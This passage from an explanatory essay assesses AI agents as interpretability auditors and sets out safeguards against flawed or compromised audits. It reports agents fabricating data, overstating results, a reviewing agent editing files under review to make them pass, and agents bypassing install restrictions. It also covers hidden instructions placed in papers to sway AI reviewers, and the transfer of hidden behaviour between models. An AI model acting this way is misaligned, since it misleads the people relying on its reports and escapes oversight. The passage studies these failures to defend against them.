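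The published answers were not always right either. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that rejected the published label would lose marks for a reasonable conclusion.

The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, yet it scored no better overall than Claude did when it received one fixed set of results and answered immediately. Haklay and colleagues point out that the agent invented new prompts to check whether its ideas generalised, and that a score based on the final answer does not measure this. That objection is fair, but an editor still can't judge an investigation by how long it took or how many experiments the agent ran.

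Haklay and colleagues suggest a partial check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The size of the change gives a distance between the heads, which they use to score an agent's grouping. For each head,

score = (*b* − *a*) / the larger of *a* and *b*,

where *a* is its average distance from the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group. On the Mary and John circuit, the published grouping averaged 0.21, the agent's 0.03 and random ones −0.28. The agent's groups were therefore better than chance but much less coherent than the experts'. This check can show that two heads behave alike, but not whether the agent has described their job correctly.

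### Optimistic agents and their critics

The agents in these tests lacked, among other things, the tacit expertise that researchers gain through practice. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a similar problem in *You and Your Research Agent*, a 2025 account of its own experience. A software agent can run a test suite to check whether its code works, but a research agent has no equivalent way to check when to accept a null result or when a finding is too good to be true. Goodfire found that its agents leaned towards optimism.

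One agent that could not download a dataset made up data and drew the trend it expected to find. Others described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", or emphasised the one input in 100 that gave a positive result. Agents also tended to treat 100 per cent accuracy caused by a bug as a breakthrough. Goodfire expected many of these habits to disappear as models improved, but GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake a year later when it dismissed a reading of 70.25.

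Agents do have one advantage over a specialist, which is their wide general knowledge. Goodfire gives the example of a genomics model that behaves differently on the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine-learning researcher might not recognise these as the three signals that end a protein, but an agent would. An agent auditing the newspaper's assistant would similarly know something about press releases, lawsuits and company reputations, which would help it think of innocent explanations for mild wording.

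Goodfire's main remedy was to have another agent criticise the work. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment by reading a record of the session. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) made this kind of criticism systematic in *The Story is Not the Science*. Their system, MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code. It reruns a study's code, compares the results with the written report, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, ten by people and 20 by AI agents.

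One agent reported that its results strongly supported its hypothesis, although the circuit it had identified retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. Another agent calculated its main measure on only the first 20 examples without saying so. MechEvalAgent used the full dataset and got 0.72 instead of 0.66. The human reviewer had found no problem with the calculation. MechEvalAgent also found faults in the researchers' own projects, including missing code for experiments reported in a paper.

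Overall, human experts identified 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and raised 51 others. The comparison somewhat favours the software, because Bai and colleagues ran it three times and counted a problem if any run reported it, while only one person reviewed each project. Some of the extra problems were also matters of interpretation, such as whether repeated code counts as redundant. The software usually took less than half an hour on an agent's project, while people spent an average of 2.2 hours on each review.

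The full reviewing system, which could read and run the code, agreed with the human experts more than 80 per cent of the time. When it could read only the final report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45 per cent on average. An editor who pastes an agent's report into a second chatbot and asks whether it looks sound therefore gets a much weaker check.

The reviewing agent had some of the same faults as the agents it reviewed. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files under review to make them pass, though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access to the files and monitor them for changes. Goodfire had a related problem when agents that could not install software the normal way realised they could do it through a notebook. An agent that runs an audit should have a copy of the evidence and a separate machine or account.

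Newer systems include a critic from the start. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a team of agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 with a library of 32 interpretability methods. One agent repeats successful experiments with other methods, datasets or models, and GPT-5.4 reviews the work independently. When the system reproduced 16 published papers, human experts and Claude Opus 5 rated its experiments more reliable than those of Claude Code and an earlier automated scientist.

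In one of its own studies, Mechanist tested whether a model can separate a fact from another person's belief about it. If James thinks a football final is in Los Angeles but it is in New Jersey, the model should be able to report both. Mechanist found an attention head in Pythia-1B that seemed to handle other people's beliefs. Switching it off cut accuracy on questions about those beliefs from 86 to 34 per cent. Accuracy on the facts was still 71 per cent, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Beginners tend to leave out controls like these last two measurements, but the software included them.

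### Is the gap closing, or has the burden moved?

There is some evidence that more capable models are better investigators. In SAEScientist-Bench, agents' scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a general index of model ability. Claude Opus 5 averaged 65.41, compared with 62.57 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.28, compared with 54.34 for GPT-5.5. These gains are small compared with the remaining gap to the expert reference score of 85.56, and Opus 4.8's score varied between runs by more than the difference between the two Claude models.

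The other results are from older models. Haklay and colleagues used a model from 2025, and the strongest models in HYVE's tests date from early 2026. None of these studies includes a model released after September 2026, so they probably understate what the best agents can do now. The code errors that limited GPT-5.4 are the most likely to have become rarer, since an agent can see right away that its code has crashed. It gets no such signal when it misreads a result, and Claude Opus 5 still made that mistake on Portuguese.

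On a less hopeful reading, agents move the difficulty from doing the analysis to judging it. Someone who can't write a hook used to get stuck at the start. With an agent, that person gets a finished report with graphs and a confidently worded conclusion, and has to decide whether to believe it. Barez and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which an appearance of rigour leads people to trust a flawed analysis. They recommend that human experts check a random sample of an automated system's explanations, perhaps 5 per cent, without knowing which ones the software has already flagged, but a newspaper with no such expert can't do this.

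Both readings are partly right because some errors are easier to see than others. An untrained reader can notice that a "Portuguese" feature responded more strongly to English, provided the agent shows both numbers. The editor can ask for the measurements behind every conclusion and for what the agent changed inside the model. If it changed nothing, as in 16 of Claude Code's 31 investigations, the report contains no causal test. It takes more skill to notice that a test covers only half of a hypothesis, or that a line of code selects the first 20 examples. A second agent that can run the code will catch many of these subtler errors, but it missed 20 of the 87 problems that experts found.

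The agent may also use interpretability tools to make its work look rigorous when they add no evidence. Barez and colleagues cite work in which activation oracles gave agents no clear advantage, and in AuditBench, varied black-box questioning beat every white-box tool. An agent might find the editor's answer by running the assistant on a hundred pairs of stories, then add an attribution graph that contributed nothing. The conclusion could be sound, but the graph would make it look better supported than it is.

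### Trusting one model to audit another

An editor who doubts one company's model may have to rely on another company's model to investigate it. If the newspaper's assistant is gpt-oss-20b and the editor is worried about loyalty to OpenAI, Codex is an awkward choice of auditor because it runs on OpenAI's models. Finke and Casper measured slight leniency in those models, and an agent with that leniency might accept an innocent explanation too readily. Using Claude would avoid that conflict, but Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its models could conceivably be biased against OpenAI.

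Using auditors from two companies helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. MechEvalAgent missed 23 per cent of the problems that human experts found. If a second system also missed 23 per cent, the share missed by both would be about 5 per cent if their errors were independent and 23 per cent if they missed the same problems. The actual share is probably in between, since models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both had prior knowledge of the Mary and John circuit, so their agreement about it was weaker evidence than it seemed.

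Models with a common origin may share unwanted behaviour as well as knowledge. Wang and colleagues' system trained a model to give unsafe advice about laboratories, then trained a second copy of the original model on only the first model's safe answers. The second copy gave unsafe answers to 48.6 per cent of laboratory questions that included images, compared with 20.3 per cent for the original and 18.3 per cent for a copy trained on an ordinary model's safe answers. A loyalty might spread in the same way, without being visible in the training data. An auditor built from the same base model as its target, or trained on the target's output, is therefore a poor choice.

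The target model can also influence the auditing agent through what it writes. Bai and colleagues note that some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers to get better marks from AI reviewers. An agent that reads thousands of the target's replies is vulnerable to the same trick, although the target would need to have learned to attempt it. Barez and colleagues rate automated interpretability low on robustness to deception by the target model.

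The editor can reduce these risks without understanding the agent's methods. The editor can replace the company names with "Company A" and "Company B" before the auditor judges the assistant's replies, though the auditor might still guess which is which. The editor can also test the auditor on copies of the assistant, some with a planted loyalty and some trained on harmless material, without telling it which are which. The planted loyalty should be to OpenAI rather than an invented firm, because an auditor with its own bias might work well except when OpenAI is involved.

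The editor can also check an auditor's numbers by rerunning its code on another machine, even if the auditor is biased. But a rerun repeats only the tests the auditor chose. If the agent never tried a story about a lawsuit, its code will give the same reassuring result every time. A second agent should therefore write its own list of tests before seeing the first agent's report.
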